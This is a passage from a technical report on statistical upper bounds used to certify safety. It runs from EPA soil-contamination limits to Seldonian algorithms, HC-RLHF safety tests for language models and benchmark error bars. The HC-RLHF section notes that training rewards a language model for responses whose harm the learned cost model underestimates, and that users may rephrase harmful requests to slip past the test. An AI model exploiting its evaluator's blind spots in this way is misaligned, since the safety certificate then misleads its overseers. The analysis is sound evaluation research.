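Land's limit is useless for the gamma sample, where all the other limits cover the true mean. It is the only limit that covers the true mean for the lognormal sample. Singh and colleagues nevertheless call the gamma limit of 3,278 reasonable because, they argue, the lognormal model inflates the mean to levels that do not occur in practice.

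They have a point, because if the values are in mg/kg, slightly more than half of that mean of 13,360 comes from concentrations above 1,000,000 mg/kg, and a kilogram of soil cannot contain more than a kilogram of contaminant. But removing the impossible values only lowers the mean to about 6,400, which is still above every limit except Land's. The limit varies by a factor of 27 depending on the assumed shape of the distribution, and a sample of 20 is too small to determine which shape is right.

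### Populations taken from real sites

Kern Statistical Services' *Performance Evaluation of UCL Estimation Methods* (2013), written for Michigan's environmental regulator, treated nine large sets of field measurements as complete populations with known means, so it did not have to choose a theoretical distribution for them. The measurements included the pesticide DDT in floodplains, PCBs in fish and river sediment, and metals in soil. The study also used two simulated populations. It drew 5,000 samples from each population at each of five sizes between 9 and 30, and applied 16 methods to them.

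Michigan's compliance decisions often rest on nine samples. At that size, only four methods had adequate coverage for most populations: Land's limit, the Chebyshev limits with nominal confidence raised to 97.5% and to 99%, and the highest measurement. With larger samples, bootstrap-t and two other methods had coverage consistently close to 95%.

The highest measurement succeeds as an upper limit because it is below the true mean only if every sample is. With nine samples, this happens at most 5% of the time if at least 28% of the site lies above the mean. With 1,000 model losses, the same 5% limit requires only 0.3% of answers to have losses above the expected loss. The developer's highest loss is therefore very likely a valid bound, but at 2 nats it is eight times the threshold.

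Nearly all methods did badly on the combined DDT measurements from four floodplain areas, especially with small samples. Kern Statistical Services suggests that the cause was the mixture of highly and moderately contaminated land. This mixture is a milder version of the extreme ones in the 1956 proof. Without the highly contaminated area, most methods performed reasonably well with moderate and large samples.

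### What ProUCL recommends now

Most assessors leave the choice of method to ProUCL, EPA's statistical software. The program checks how well the data fit normal, lognormal and gamma distributions, and its output includes recommendations and cautions, according to an EPA fact sheet (2022). With version 4.00.04, EPA told users to avoid the lognormal distribution and to prefer limits such as Chebyshev's for highly skewed data. But in the current version, 5.2, released in June 2022, the agency no longer recommends Chebyshev limits.

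EPA's *ProUCL Software* explains that earlier versions put coverage first, which the Chebyshev and lognormal limits could achieve by grossly overestimating the mean. This protects against declaring a contaminated site clean but makes it likely that a clean site will be declared contaminated. Version 5.2 is designed to balance the two errors. It recommends Land's limit only for moderate to large samples that are convincingly lognormal, and never recommends a gamma or bootstrap limit for fewer than ten samples. When the data are too skewed or too few, the program recommends no limit and advises the user to check that the sampling was random, consider whether small areas of high concentration explain the skewness, and consult a statistician.

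Leah Stuchal, who reviewed version 5.2 for Florida's environmental regulator, objected to the loss of coverage. Her *Review of ProUCL Version 5.2* (2023) notes that the new version often uses Student's t where the old one used Chebyshev. In simulations by EPA's own contractor, the recommended limit had 80% coverage for ten samples from moderately skewed lognormal data. Florida's rules require at least ten samples, and at that minimum, she writes, "the 95 UCL is really an 80 UCL", which users learn only if they study an appendix. She advised staying with version 5.1.

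EPA is right that a limit far above the mean can be a poor basis for a decision. But a regulator who accepts a 20% chance of passing a contaminated site can choose β = 0.20 and say so. Labeling the same limit "95%" hides a failure rate four times the permitted 5%.

### From soil samples to model losses

The z-bound's excess failure rate is roughly proportional to γ/√N, so the bound fails about as often with 1,000 losses with a skewness of 7 as with 20 soil samples with a skewness of 1, which is about 7.5% of the time. For the model with a loss of 200 nats on one answer in 2,000, the losses have a skewness of about 43. Testing that model on 1,000 answers gives about the same γ/√N as taking 20 samples from the most skewed distribution in the 2002 simulations.

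EPA's alternatives would not have detected that model. On the developer's 1,000 answers, the skewness-adjusted limit is 0.233 nats, the limit from a gamma distribution with the same mean and standard deviation is 0.236, and the Chebyshev limit is 0.283. The dangerous model's expected loss is 0.30, but 61% of samples from it contain no 200-nat answer, and those samples typically give the same three limits.

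A model developer can collect data more easily than someone testing soil, because each additional answer requires only a question with a known correct answer and a little computing, rather than a crew and a laboratory. Fifteen soil samples have a 5% chance of missing contamination that covers 18% of a site. With 1,000 answers, the developer has the same chance of missing a type of failure that affects 0.3% of questions. The developer can therefore use strict methods such as betting, which need more data.

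Unlike unclipped cross-entropy, the concentration of a contaminant in soil has a ceiling, because a kilogram of soil cannot contain more than a kilogram of contaminant. This ceiling is too high to give a useful strict bound directly. With 15 samples, the margin in Hoeffding's simple bound would be about 316,000 mg/kg. But it can rule out the extreme tails of models like the lognormal. Kern Statistical Services removed such a tail by cutting off one of its simulated populations at the highest concentration seen in fish.

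## Safety tests based on Student's t, 2017 to 2025

EPA's assessors compute an upper limit and then decide whether a site is clean. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed building the same decision into machine learning. Their algorithms test the model they have trained and release it only if an upper bound on its expected harm is low enough. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. A Seldonian algorithm must satisfy

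P(the returned model's expected harm exceeds δ) ≤ β

The user defines harm and chooses the threshold δ and the failure probability β. The designer must guarantee the inequality without knowing the data's distribution. As with any certificate, the probability is over the draw of the data.

### Candidate data and safety data

The basic algorithm has four steps.

1. Split the data into candidate data and safety data. The 2017 regression algorithms use 20% for the first and 80% for the second.
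2. Choose one candidate model using only the candidate data. The search looks for an accurate model that will probably pass the test, and it doubles the predicted margin because an optimistic prediction would select models that then fail.
3. Compute an upper bound on the candidate's expected harm from the safety data.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at most δ. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

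The split matters because an upper bound is valid only for a model chosen without using the sample. If an algorithm tests many models on the same data and keeps one that passes, it favors models that happen to do well on that sample. Thomas and colleagues point out that the failure probability can then be as high as β times the number of models.

One remedy is to divide β by the number of models. Suppose the developer with 1,000 held-out answers had used them to compare 20 versions of the model. Each version would need β = 0.0025 instead of 0.05, which raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 2.81. For a version with the same mean and standard deviation, the upper bound would rise from 0.231 to 0.253 nats, and the version would fail the test. With a split, the developer tests only one candidate and can use the full β. But the problem returns if the developer retrains after a failed test and reuses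 the same safety data.

"No Solution Found" counts as safe because the existing system is assumed to be able to stay in use, so an algorithm that always returns it trivially satisfies the inequality. If the losses are unbounded, the 1956 theorem implies that a strict algorithm can do little better.

### Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms

A Seldonian algorithm needs a strict bound, such as Hoeffding's inequality for losses with a known range. Thomas and his co-authors call algorithms that rely on Student's t or the bootstrap "quasi-Seldonian". *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) defines these as algorithms that rest on "reasonable but false assumptions", and gives appeals to the Central Limit Theorem as an example.

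Their main argument for the approximate kind is that strict bounds can require an impractical amount of data, because they must hold for every distribution within the range. They add that scientists already rely on Student's t and the bootstrap, even in high-risk medical research. They see quasi-Seldonian algorithms as a middle ground between strict algorithms and even weaker variants that could return a model from any amount of data but would not give satisfying guarantees.

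The argument that strict methods need too much data was stronger at the time than it is now, because the strict algorithms used Hoeffding's simple bound and the betting method of 2020 needs far less data. The medical precedent shows that the approximation is common, but not how often it fails.

Thomas and colleagues also acknowledged that users of their approach may not know which false assumptions an algorithm makes, and that some of these assumptions would make it irresponsible to use. They therefore said that designers should state the assumptions and try to keep the failure rate at or near β for most problems. The 2019 supplement adds that a designer should not relabel a t-based algorithm as Seldonian by restricting it to problems with normally distributed sums, when the sums in real problems are only approximately normal.

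The distinction has been hard to maintain. UMass' *AI Safety*, the group's own overview, calls two grade-prediction algorithms Seldonian although both use Student's t, and it says that Seldonian algorithms guarantee their result with high probability.

### Failure rates in the 2017 and 2019 experiments

The 2017 paper compares algorithms based on Hoeffding's inequality and Student's t on simulated job applicants. The algorithms predict an applicant's aptitude from a résumé score. Harm is the difference between two groups in average prediction error, with a threshold of 0.1 and β = 0.05. Ordinary regression produced an average difference of 0.67. In 2,000 trials, the Hoeffding version never returned a model above the threshold, but it needed about 500,000 applicants to return a model more than half the time. The Student's t version needed about 1,500, and its failure rate also stayed below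 5%.

This is weak evidence for the t-bound, because the simulation satisfies the bound's assumption that errors are normal. Aptitudes and résumé scores are normally distributed within each group and the predictions are linear, so the prediction errors are also normal and the t-bound is strict. The test is also conservative. It allots β/2 to a difference in each direction, but any one model can exceed the threshold in only one direction, so the true failure rate is at most about 2.5%. The simulation does violate the Hoeffding version's assumption that errors are bounded, since normal errors have no maximum.

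Thomas and colleagues then used the grades of 43,303 Brazilian university students. Three standard methods overpredicted men's grades relative to women's by 0.27 or 0.28 points on a four-point scale. The t-based algorithms kept the difference to 0.03 or less, within their threshold of 0.05. But each run trained on all but one of the students, so the 43,303 runs were almost identical. They show that the algorithms can find a fair model for these students, but they don't show how often the safety test fails.

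The 2019 paper adds a classifier that predicts whether a student's average grade will be above 3.0. Across 250 trials, only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five fairness definitions tested. These definitions compare error rates or rates of positive predictions, so no single student can contribute a huge loss.

An experiment on diabetes comes closer to a skewed safety loss. The algorithm adjusts two settings in the formula for a patient's insulin dose before a meal. Harm is measured by a penalty for low blood sugar. The penalty is never negative and can be large on a bad day. The algorithm bounds the harm of the doctor's initial settings and tests 27 alternatives on the same data, so it uses β/28 for each bound. In 200 trials on one simulated patient, it never returned settings that made low blood sugar worse. Without a step that reduced the variance of the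 estimates, it sometimes did, but "with probability well below 0.05".

Dividing 0.05 by 28 raises the normal multiplier from 1.645 to 2.91. That leaves a lot of room for errors due to skewness, particularly if only some of the alternatives are harmful. A single certificate at β = 0.05 uses the 1.645 multiplier, so it lacks this extra room.

None of these experiments measures coverage. An algorithm fails only if it selects a harmful candidate and that candidate passes the test. If it rarely selects one, its failure rate is low no matter how poor the bound is.

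### High-Confidence Safe RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applied the framework to language models. Thomas is one of the paper's two senior authors.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that score well with a reward model, a second network that imitates human preferences. Safe RLHF, an earlier method, scores helpfulness with a reward model and harmfulness with a separate cost model. Training maximizes the average reward while trying to keep the average cost at or below zero, but Safe RLHF does not check afterwards whether the average cost met that limit. High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF) adds this check.

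The cost model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person has marked the more harmful one. If the two responses have costs C₁ and C₂, the model's probability that the first is more harmful is

1 / (1 + e^(−(C₁ − C₂)))

Training adjusts the costs so that these probabilities fit the human choices. The algorithm then works as follows.

1. Split the prompts into training prompts and N safety prompts.
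2. Fine-tune the language model for high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. During training, try to keep the mean cost plus K standard deviations at or below the threshold.
3. Generate a response to each safety prompt and score it with the cost model.
4. Compute the t-bound on the mean cost. Release the model if the bound is at most the threshold, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

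(The paper's listing compares the bound on the raw costs with zero, which is correct only for a threshold of zero.)

The margin K in the training step is 4t/√B + 2t′/√N, where B is the number of samples in a training batch and t and t′ are the Student's t multipliers for B and N values. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. The factors enlarge the margin because training repeatedly evaluates the model on the same prompts, which makes the model look safer than it is.

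The safety set has 4,000 prompts and β is 0.1, so the safety test adds only 0.020 standard deviations to the mean cost. The training constraint adds K standard deviations, which is about 0.50 if B is 128, the number of responses that the four graphics processors produce per step. Training therefore aims for a mean cost half a standard deviation below the threshold, and a model that gets anywhere near this target will pass the test easily.

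### What the experiments show

Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models (Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B) and compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF. For two of the models, they report how a GPT-4-class model judged responses to 100 unseen prompts.

| Model | Criterion | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46 | 25 | 29 |
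| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57 | 14 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49 | 18 | 33 |

The extra caution did not make the models less helpful. The advantage in harmlessness is less certain, since two equally harmless models would produce a gap as large as 46 to 29 about 6% of the time. These comparisons test the training method, not the guarantee.

To test the guarantee, the researchers ran 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B and a threshold of zero, drawing 1,000 training examples for each trial by resampling. Every candidate passed the safety test, and none was unsafe on a large held-out set. Even if the trials were independent, zero failures in 30 would only show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 9.5%, barely under the permitted 10%. More importantly, the safety test never had an unsafe model to reject, so a test that passed every model would have had the same results.

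Another experiment varied the threshold for Llama 3.2-3B, with one trial per threshold. It used 72,000 samples for training and 4,000 for the safety test. A model counted as safe if its mean cost on a large held-out set met the threshold.

| Threshold on mean cost | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| HC-RLHF | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

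The difference at −9 and −12 probably comes from the extra margin during training, because the HC-RLHF models were already safe before the test. It would have been more informative to run the safety test on the two unsafe Safe RLHF models, ideally many times with fresh prompts.

### What a larger safety set would mend

The algorithm releases an unsafe model only if the upper t-bound is below that model's true mean cost. If the costs are normally distributed, this happens with probability at most β, so the probability of releasing an unsafe model is also at most β.

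The proof for HC-RLHF assumes that the costs, and therefore their sample mean, are normally distributed. Chittepu and colleagues defend this assumption with the Central Limit Theorem. But the proof needs exact normality, and by Cramér's 1936 theorem, a mean of independent costs is exactly normal only if every individual cost is. Real cost scores will almost never meet this condition, so the guarantee is only asymptotic. HC-RLHF is therefore a quasi-Seldonian algorithm under the 2019 definitions, and its theorem does what the supplement warned against.

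A larger safety set fixes this problem, and 4,000 prompts may be enough. At β = 0.1, the leading correction for skewness adds about 0.125γ/√N to the failure rate, where γ is the skewness and N is the number of prompts. For N = 4,000, this is about 0.002γ, so the failure rate stays below 11% if the skewness is at most 5.

The paper states no maximum cost, and without one, no safety set is large enough for a strict guarantee. If a kind of prompt is rarer than about one in 1,740, a set of 4,000 prompts has more than a 10% chance of containing none of that kind. To raise the mean cost by 0.1, responses to such prompts would need costs about 174 points above the rest. That seems unlikely for a score whose tested thresholds run from 0 to −12, but the theorem does not exclude it. Doubling the safety set halves the frequency of the prompts it may miss, but those prompts could still raise the mean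 by 0.1 if their costs were twice as far above the rest.

Knowing the range of the costs solves this problem. The paper's appendix gives a stricter version of the test that replaces the t-bound with Hoeffding's simple bound. For N = 4,000 and β = 0.1, its margin is 1.7% of the range. The paper gives no range and reports no results for this version, but it looks practical. If costs lay between −20 and 20, the margin would be 0.68 points. If the standard deviation were 5, the t-bound's margin would be only 0.10, but the training constraint would already set a target mean 2.5 points below the threshold. Most models that met that constraint would therefore pass the stricter test too.

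The developer could impose this range of −20 to 20. Raising every cost below −20 to −20 can only increase the mean, so an upper bound on the new mean is also valid for the old one. Lowering every cost above 20 to 20 can reduce the mean, so the bound may no longer hold for the original costs. Capping cross-entropy in this way would discard losses that have a definite meaning. But a cost score has no natural unit, so a developer loses little by defining it with a ceiling from the start.

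**A learned cost instead of harm.** The guarantee covers the average output of the cost model. A larger safety set makes the estimate of this average more precise but does not correct the cost model's mistakes. Training makes those mistakes worse, because it rewards the language model for responses whose harm the cost model underestimates. Chittepu and colleagues describe this effect for reward models, where the score keeps rising while the quality of the responses falls. Keeping the safety prompts out of training does not prevent this, because the same cost model is used in both training and the safety test.

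The threshold, a mean cost of zero, also has no fixed meaning in terms of harm. Safe RLHF's cost model has extra training terms that raise the costs of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones. HC-RLHF leaves these terms out, so its fit to human choices depends only on the difference in cost between two responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to every cost would not change this fit, but it could make a passing model fail.

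Even if zero is well calibrated, a model with a low average cost can still give harmful responses. If 90% of responses have a cost of −5 and 10% have a cost of 20, the mean is −2.5 and the model passes at a threshold of zero.

The guarantee assumes that the prompts users send after release will have the same mix as the safety prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, and adding more safety prompts from the same mix would not reveal this rephrasing.

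Having people mark each of the 4,000 responses as harmful or harmless would help more than a larger safety set. The scores would then be 0 or 1, so the exact binomial bound would apply without any assumption about normality or an unknown ceiling. If the reviewers found no harmful response, the developer could certify at β = 0.1 that fewer than 0.06% of responses to such prompts are harmful by the reviewers' standard.

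## Measured failure rates of the approximation, 2021 to 2026

The HC-RLHF experiments never ran the safety test on an unsafe model, so they could not measure how often the t-bound fails. Simulations like those for contaminated soil can measure this because the researcher knows the true mean.

### Losses between 0 and 1

Bates and colleagues ran such simulations in 2021 to choose an upper bound for their method, risk-controlling prediction sets. The method lets a model answer with a set of possibilities, such as several diagnoses for one brain scan. A larger set is less likely to omit the right answer, so it has a lower loss. The method uses held-out data to compute an upper bound on the expected loss for every set size, then picks the smallest size for which the bound is below the threshold at that size and all larger ones.

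For each setting they drew one million samples. The samples contained between 100 and 10,000 losses, the expected loss was 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001, and the main results use β = 0.10. In some settings every loss was either 0 or 1, so the z-bound's coverage follows exactly from the binomial distribution. It should be 90%:

| Expected loss | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | 89% | 89% |
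| 0.01 | 63% | 87% | 88% |
| 0.001 | 10% | 63% | 87% |

Coverage here depends mainly on the expected number of losses of 1 in the sample. When that number is 0.1, as in the earlier example of harm rates, coverage is 10%. When it is 1, coverage is 63%, and when it is 10, coverage is 87% or 88%. A sample of 1,000 test cases is therefore far too small for a failure that affects one case in 1,000, though it is plenty for one that affects one case in ten.

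In the other settings, the losses came from beta distributions, which are continuous between 0 and 1. At the smallest mean, their skewness was about 6.2, 2.0 or 0.63, nearly the same range as in the 2002 gamma simulations for contaminated soil. The z-bound missed its target in most settings across both kinds of loss, so Bates and colleagues left it out when they compared how tight the bounds were. Some of those misses must have been small, because a million samples are enough to detect a shortfall of a tenth of a percentage point. At a skewness of 6.2, the leading Edgeworth correction predicts a failure rate of about 18% for 100 losses but 10.8% for 10,000.

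The simulations were repeated with β = 0.01 and β = 0.001. For 0-or-1 losses with a mean of 0.1 and N = 100, the binomial distribution gives a failure rate of 11.7% at β = 0.10, close to the 10% target. At β = 0.001 the failure rate is 0.78%, almost eight times the permitted 0.1%.

For bounded losses, Bates and colleagues recommend strict bounds, using the exact binomial bound if every loss is 0 or 1 and the betting bound otherwise. They also suggest a sample of 1,000 to 10,000 cases, which is roughly enough to bring a strict bound within 10% of the true expected loss. A sample of that size does not ensure that the z-bound lies above the true expected loss.

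### Losses without a ceiling

The same paper tested the z-bound on unbounded losses from gamma, lognormal and squared-t distributions (a squared-t variable is the square of a Student's t variable). Each family had a light-tailed and a heavy-tailed version, all with a mean of 1. The z-bound nearly reaches its 90% coverage target on the light-tailed versions but "drastically undercovers" on the heavy-tailed ones.

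The light-tailed lognormal version has a standard deviation of 0.53 and a skewness of 1.75, and its largest 1% of losses contribute 3% of the mean. The heavy-tailed version has a standard deviation of 7.3 and a skewness of 414, and its largest 1% contribute 37%. The skewness rule requires about 480 losses in the light-tailed case and 27 million in the heavy-tailed case to keep the failure rate below 11% when the target is 10%, but the largest simulated samples had only 10,000 losses.

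About 37% of samples of 100 contain none of the largest 1% of losses. If such a sample has the same mean (0.63) and standard deviation (1.48) as the other 99% of the heavy-tailed lognormal distribution, the z-bound is 0.82, which is below the true mean of 1.

The Pinelis–Utev bound reached its target in these simulations. It is 1.25 for the same sample because it adds a much larger margin. But the inequality requires the certifier to know the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, and Bates and colleagues estimated this ratio from each sample. For this sample the estimate is 2.3, but the true ratio is 7.3, which gives no finite bound for N = 100.

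The squared-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom has infinite variance, so its ratio is infinite and the inequality does not apply at any sample size. (The z-bound's coverage still approaches 90% as the sample size grows, because the distribution is a borderline case in the 1997 theorem of Giné, Götze and Mason.) The estimated version's good coverage is therefore an empirical finding about six distributions. It does not extend to the model with a loss of 200 nats on one answer in 2,000, because most samples of 1,000 answers from that model give far too low an estimate of the ratio.

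Bates and colleagues advise using the z-bound when "the losses are believed to be light-tailed" and the sample is moderately large, and the Pinelis–Utev bound otherwise. The z-bound was much tighter in every case, which gives certifiers an incentive to assume light tails.

### Error bars for language-model benchmarks

Since 2024, researchers who test language models have argued over the same approximation, which Miller defended. Benchmark reports usually print the highest score in bold without a test of whether the lead could be due to chance. Miller proposed reporting each score with the number of questions and a standard error computed with the Central Limit Theorem. The theorem applies to any score with finite variance if there are many questions, so he considered the more laborious bootstrap unnecessary in ordinary cases. His formula also handles partial credit. By his account, the developers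 of Llama 3 had applied the formula for right-or-wrong scores to fractional scores as well, which tends to make the error bars too wide.

Bowyer and colleagues replied in 2025 that many important benchmarks have few questions. The AIME mathematics competition has 15 problems, and MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, has 75. FrontierMath has about 300 problems, but they fall into 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. Expert questions are expensive to produce. CUAD, a benchmark of 510 labelled legal contracts, cost an estimated $2 million.

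A simulation measured coverage using 100 true accuracies drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, it generated 200 sets of right-or-wrong answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and the whole procedure was repeated five times. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the Central Limit Theorem contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also had less than 95% coverage.

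Much of the shortfall comes from zero-width intervals, which arise when every answer is right or every answer is wrong. Bowyer and colleagues found such intervals in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and from the 15-question AIME. In their simulation, every number of correct answers is equally likely, so the model gets all 100 questions right or all wrong in 2 of 101 sets. These intervals always miss the true accuracy and account for 2.0 of the 7.5 percentage points of failures. With 10 questions, they make up 18% of all intervals.

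A formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927 avoids this problem. It keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard deviation from each candidate accuracy instead of estimating it from the sample. After 20 correct answers out of 20, Wilson's 95% interval runs from 84% to 100%. Wilson's interval performed well in the simulations, as did Bayesian intervals. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval was wider than necessary.

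The success of the Bayesian intervals should be discounted somewhat, because they were based on the assumption that all accuracies were equally likely, and the simulation drew accuracies the same way. This guarantees correct coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions of accuracy, and found that the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than those from the Central Limit Theorem. But a developer certifies one model, and coverage averaged over many accuracies can hide poor coverage at that model's accuracy. For instance, a model with a true accuracy of 99% answers 100 out of 100 questions correctly with probability 37%, so the Central Limit Theorem interval covers the true accuracy at most 63% of the time.

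### Coverage by sample size in evalstats

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, September 2026) tested a wider range of methods for evaluations with at most 100 items. The paper accompanies evalstats, a free Python package that chooses a statistical method to suit the data. Its simulations cover right-or-wrong scores with 12 pass rates between 2% and 98%, and continuous scores between 0 and 1 with 14 distributions of different shapes, including one in which 70% of the scores are zero. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals, averaged over these distributions, and its last column gives the lowest coverage for any one distribution and sample size.

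| Scores | Interval | N = 15 | N = 50 | N = 100 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | Normal approximation | 69.1% | 87.5% | 91.3% | 16.6% |
| Right or wrong | Wilson | 95.6% | 95.2% | 94.6% | 90.8% |
| Continuous | Student's t | 87.9% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 37.6% |
| Continuous | Student's t on log-odds | 95.4% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 90.4% |

For right-or-wrong scores, the 91.3% coverage at N = 100 is close to the 92.5% that Bowyer and colleagues found, but these averages depend on the mix of distributions. Arawjo also drew random subsets from large benchmarks and treated the score on the full benchmark as the truth. The normal approximation's intervals then contained the true score 84.9% of the time with 15 questions and 94.9% with 100, probably because fewer of the pass rates were close to 0% or 100%. The lowest coverage matters more than the average for a certificate. At a pass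 rate of 2%, 74% of samples of 15 contain no passes, which gives an interval of zero width.

Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong scores and the log-odds version of Student's interval for continuous ones, and strongly advises against using the bootstrap with fewer than 100 items. The log-odds version converts scores to a scale on which 0 and 1 are infinitely far away, so it needs a known minimum and maximum. The study did not focus on unbounded scores, but a footnote suggests mapping them onto the range from 0 to 1 when they form a finite set. Using the largest cross-entropy loss in the sample as the maximum would assume that no larger loss exists.

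Both benchmark studies measured two-sided intervals, while a certificate uses only the upper end. Suppose 2% of a model's outputs are harmful and the tester examines 100. The two-sided normal interval misses the true rate about 13.4% of the time, and nearly all of these misses would let an unsafe model pass. In 13.3% of samples, no outputs are harmful and the upper end is too low. The lower end is too high in only about 0.1% of samples.

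### Clustered questions

All these simulations except one by Bowyer and colleagues drew each score independently. Real benchmarks often group related questions, and ten questions about a passage can provide little more information than one if the same error in processing the passage affects every answer.

Miller recommends a formula from the social sciences that accounts for this:

(clustered standard error)² = (ordinary standard error)² + (1/N²) × sum of (scoreᵢ − mean)(scoreⱼ − mean)

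The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group. If the scores within a group are unrelated, positive and negative products roughly cancel and the standard error hardly changes. If all scores within a group are identical, each group counts as a single question.

He applied the formula to Anthropic models on the benchmarks DROP and RACE-H, which test reading comprehension, and MGSM, which consists of the same school mathematics problems in many languages. The last two columns of the table, which follow from his ratios, show how many independent questions would give the same precision, and how often a one-sided 5% bound would fail if the tester ignored the grouping, even with a perfect normal approximation.

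| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error / ordinary error | Equivalent independent questions | Failure rate if ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,030 | 29% |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 710 | 19% |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,890 | 7% |

Adding more questions of the same kind does not reduce these failure rates. If DROP had ten times as many passages, both standard errors would shrink but their ratio would stay the same. The strict bounds do not prevent these failures either, because they also assume independent losses.

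The developer's certificate is sensitive to this too. Suppose the 1,000 answers come from 100 documents with ten questions each, and the losses of two answers from the same document have a correlation of r. The variance of the sample mean is then 1 + 9r times what it would be if the answers were independent. At r = 0.3, the 1,000 answers give about as much precision as 270 independent ones, the z-bound rises from 0.231 to 0.260 nats, and the model fails. Any correlation above 0.17 raises the bound above the threshold of 0.25.

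The clustered formula is an approximation that requires many groups. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions and found that neither the ordinary nor the clustered intervals had correct coverage in small samples. Only a Bayesian method that modeled the groups had correct coverage, and it again used the model that had generated the data.

If all groups have the same size, the certifier can instead use a strict method that treats the average loss within each group as one loss. N becomes the number of groups, and the ceiling stays the same. The smaller N can weaken the bound. With 100 documents, a ceiling of 10 nats and β = 0.05, no strict method could certify a bound below 0.295 nats, even if every loss were zero. The developer would need at least 119 documents to have any chance of passing.

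Asking a model the same question many times also creates a group. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) reports a finding by Zhou and colleagues about programming tests that run each problem repeatedly. Treating all the runs as independent makes the confidence interval about twice as wide as it should be for the model's accuracy on those particular problems, and about half as wide as it should be for its accuracy on new ones. A safety certificate is about new inputs, where an interval half as wide as it should be would raise the failure rate of a bound meant to fail 5% of the time to about 21%.

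Ye explains the difference with an extreme case. If a model always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the rest, it scores 50% every time the test is repeated, but a new set of problems might contain more that it cannot solve.

Repeated runs on the same questions cannot replace more questions. In an example by Miller, the chance of a correct answer is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across questions. Compared with one run per question, two runs reduce the variance of the mean score by a third. Unlimited runs reduce it by two-thirds, as much as tripling the number of questions would. For cross-entropy, repeated runs do not reduce the variance, because the loss does not depend on sampled output.

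### Why "a few hundred" is no general rule

Bowyer and colleagues name no fixed cut-off for using the Central Limit Theorem, because the number of datapoints needed depends heavily on the context and is hard to determine beforehand. In their paper's title they warn against using the theorem with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", but they reject the reading that a few hundred are enough.

For right-or-wrong scores, the sample size needed depends mostly on the accuracy. The skewness is zero at an accuracy of 50%, 2.67 at 10% or 90%, and 9.8 at 1% or 99%. By the skewness rule for β = 0.05, a sample of 300 is large enough for accuracies between about 19% and 81%, where many benchmark scores lie. At 99%, the rule gives a minimum of about 11,700. The advice to use "a few hundred" samples is therefore reasonable for a benchmark of moderate difficulty but poor for a safety test in which failures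 are rare.

For cross-entropy, even the mean and standard deviation don't settle the question. Suppose the developer's 0.20 and 0.60 nats are the true values. The number of answers needed to keep the failure rate below 6% then depends on the shape of the distribution:

| Shape of the losses | Skewness | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two values, 0 and 2 nats | 2.67 | 860 |
| Gamma | 6 | 4,400 |
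| Lognormal | 36 | 157,000 |

The developer has 1,000 answers, which is enough only for the two-valued losses.

None of the benchmark simulations covers unclipped cross-entropy, because their scores lie between 0 and 1. Testers can avoid the poor coverage for those scores by switching to a strict bound, but that is not an option for cross-entropy without clipping. The simulations of unbounded losses by Bates and colleagues come closest, but they show only that the failure rate depends on the tail of the loss distribution, which the developer does not know.

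A developer could measure the failure rate on real losses as Arawjo did for benchmark scores. They would compute the loss on a million answers, treat those as the whole population, and count how often the z-bound from a random 1,000 falls below the population's mean. The million would almost certainly include some of the 200-nat answers that occur once in 2,000. A developer with a million independent answers would do better to certify the model on all of them, so the experiment would be more useful for judging whether 1,000 answers are enough for a later model, provided that the later model's largest losses are no rarer or more extreme than those in the pool.

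## Cross-entropy as the certified quantity, December 2025 to 2026

The developer in the running example certifies one fixed model. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, who proposed the z-bound for cross-entropy in December 2025, address the harder problem of certifying a whole region of models at once, so that a developer can retrain a model later without testing it again.

### A region of safe models

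Further training can undo what a model learned earlier. A classifier that learns new categories may forget old ones, and fine-tuning may weaken a language model's safety training. Retesting after every update takes a lot of computation, and the old test data may no longer be available. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore decide in advance which updates to allow.

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The method looks for a connected region of parameter values that contains the trained model and in which every model has an expected loss of at most δ. The region is usually a box, which sets a minimum and maximum for each parameter. After any later training, the developer moves each parameter that is outside its range to the nearest limit. The updated model is then in the box, so the guarantee applies whatever data or training method was used.

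A larger box leaves more room for learning, so an optimizer widens the intervals as far as the loss limit permits. If the model learns several tasks in turn, each task gets its own box, and later updates must stay inside all of them.

### Capping the loss on one example

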